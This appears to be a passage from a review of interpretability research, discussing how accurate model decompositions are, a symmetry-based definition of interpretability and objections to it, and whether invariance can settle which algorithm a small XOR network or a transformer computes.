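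The decomposition of the language model is also only approximate. With just the important pieces switched on, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. A 20-step search for damaging ways to reduce the supposedly unimportant pieces leaves the output moderately close to the original, but a 320-step search destroys it. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every such search, since an attacker can exploit tiny accidental effects of unused weights, but they haven't settled how much resistance is enough.

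### Defining interpretability through symmetries

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, argue that the field lacks a definition of interpretability that one can test or design for. They propose four conditions. These are not weight symmetries, because three of them concern the relation between a model and a particular human user:

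- **Inference equivariance.** Translating an input into the user's terms and letting the user predict the answer gives the same result as running the model and translating its answer.
- **Information invariance.** The model compresses its input without losing anything relevant to the task. Otherwise, checking the first condition is hopeless: a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2^100 possible values.
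- **Concept-closure invariance.** Translation preserves meaning, so "black" may become "noir" but not "un".
- **Structural invariance.** The model belongs to a class that the user can reason about, such as linear models.

Their example of the fourth condition also involves XOR. A student who can reason only about linear models can't follow a model that computes XOR, but a researcher who also understands terms of the form max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) can. That term is h2 in the XOR network from the first section, so the researcher could follow that network on binary inputs.

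The definition excludes sparse autoencoders, because the path from their features to the model's answer can be arbitrarily complicated. Barbiero and colleagues criticise mechanistic interpretability more generally for producing too much information in terms that don't match human concepts. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) takes a similar approach, requiring aligned concepts, formal interaction and reasoning that a user with limited capacity can manage.

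Joshi and colleagues raise two objections. First, Barbiero and colleagues don't explain how violating one of the symmetries leads to a particular failure in practice. This is fair, because they list the methods that each condition rules out but report no experiments in which those methods fail for the predicted reason. Second, favouring symmetries that suit humans could create a streetlight effect, where researchers overlook structure that affects the model's behaviour but doesn't match any human concept. Barbiero and colleagues could reply that such a model isn't interpretable to that user. That answer is consistent, but it doesn't help anyone who has to find out what the model is doing.

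Joshi and colleagues want researchers to check whether the ambiguity left by their evidence matters for the task. A yes-or-no classifier can work under any invertible linear change of coordinates, but editing one stored fact requires identifying individual elements. In a pilot study, they examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed.

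### Could invariance settle the algorithm?

Suppose a method passed the first two tests perfectly and gave the same output for every equivalent copy of the XOR network in any axes. "Counting with a carry" and "OR and not AND" could both describe all those copies, so invariance alone gives no reason to prefer either. Interventions can distinguish them only once we decide whether outputs of 2 and 1 count as different.

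We could express that choice as a symmetry by treating all outputs above 0.5 as equivalent. Both readings are then acceptable. Without this symmetry, the logical reading fails, but counting and the "start from 1" rule that the sparse autoencoder produced both remain acceptable. Choosing the symmetries can narrow the list of algorithms, but the network's weights don't determine which symmetries to choose.

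A method with too much invariance can't answer the question. In the equality task, an invertible map turned the hidden state (e1, a) into (e1, e2), so a method that ignores every invertible change of coordinates can't detect whether the network has made the comparison yet.

*Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026) uses symmetry to extract the algorithm with which a transformer classifies new examples from a few labelled ones in its prompt. A transformer could run a simple algorithm but store its intermediate results in axes that rotate from layer to layer, which would make the algorithm hard to recognise. The paper applies a new random transformation at every layer each time the network runs, because the weights could absorb a fixed one. The constrained network behaves like the original and is easier to read. But two networks with the same behaviour can use different algorithms, so the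 original network might not use the extracted steps.
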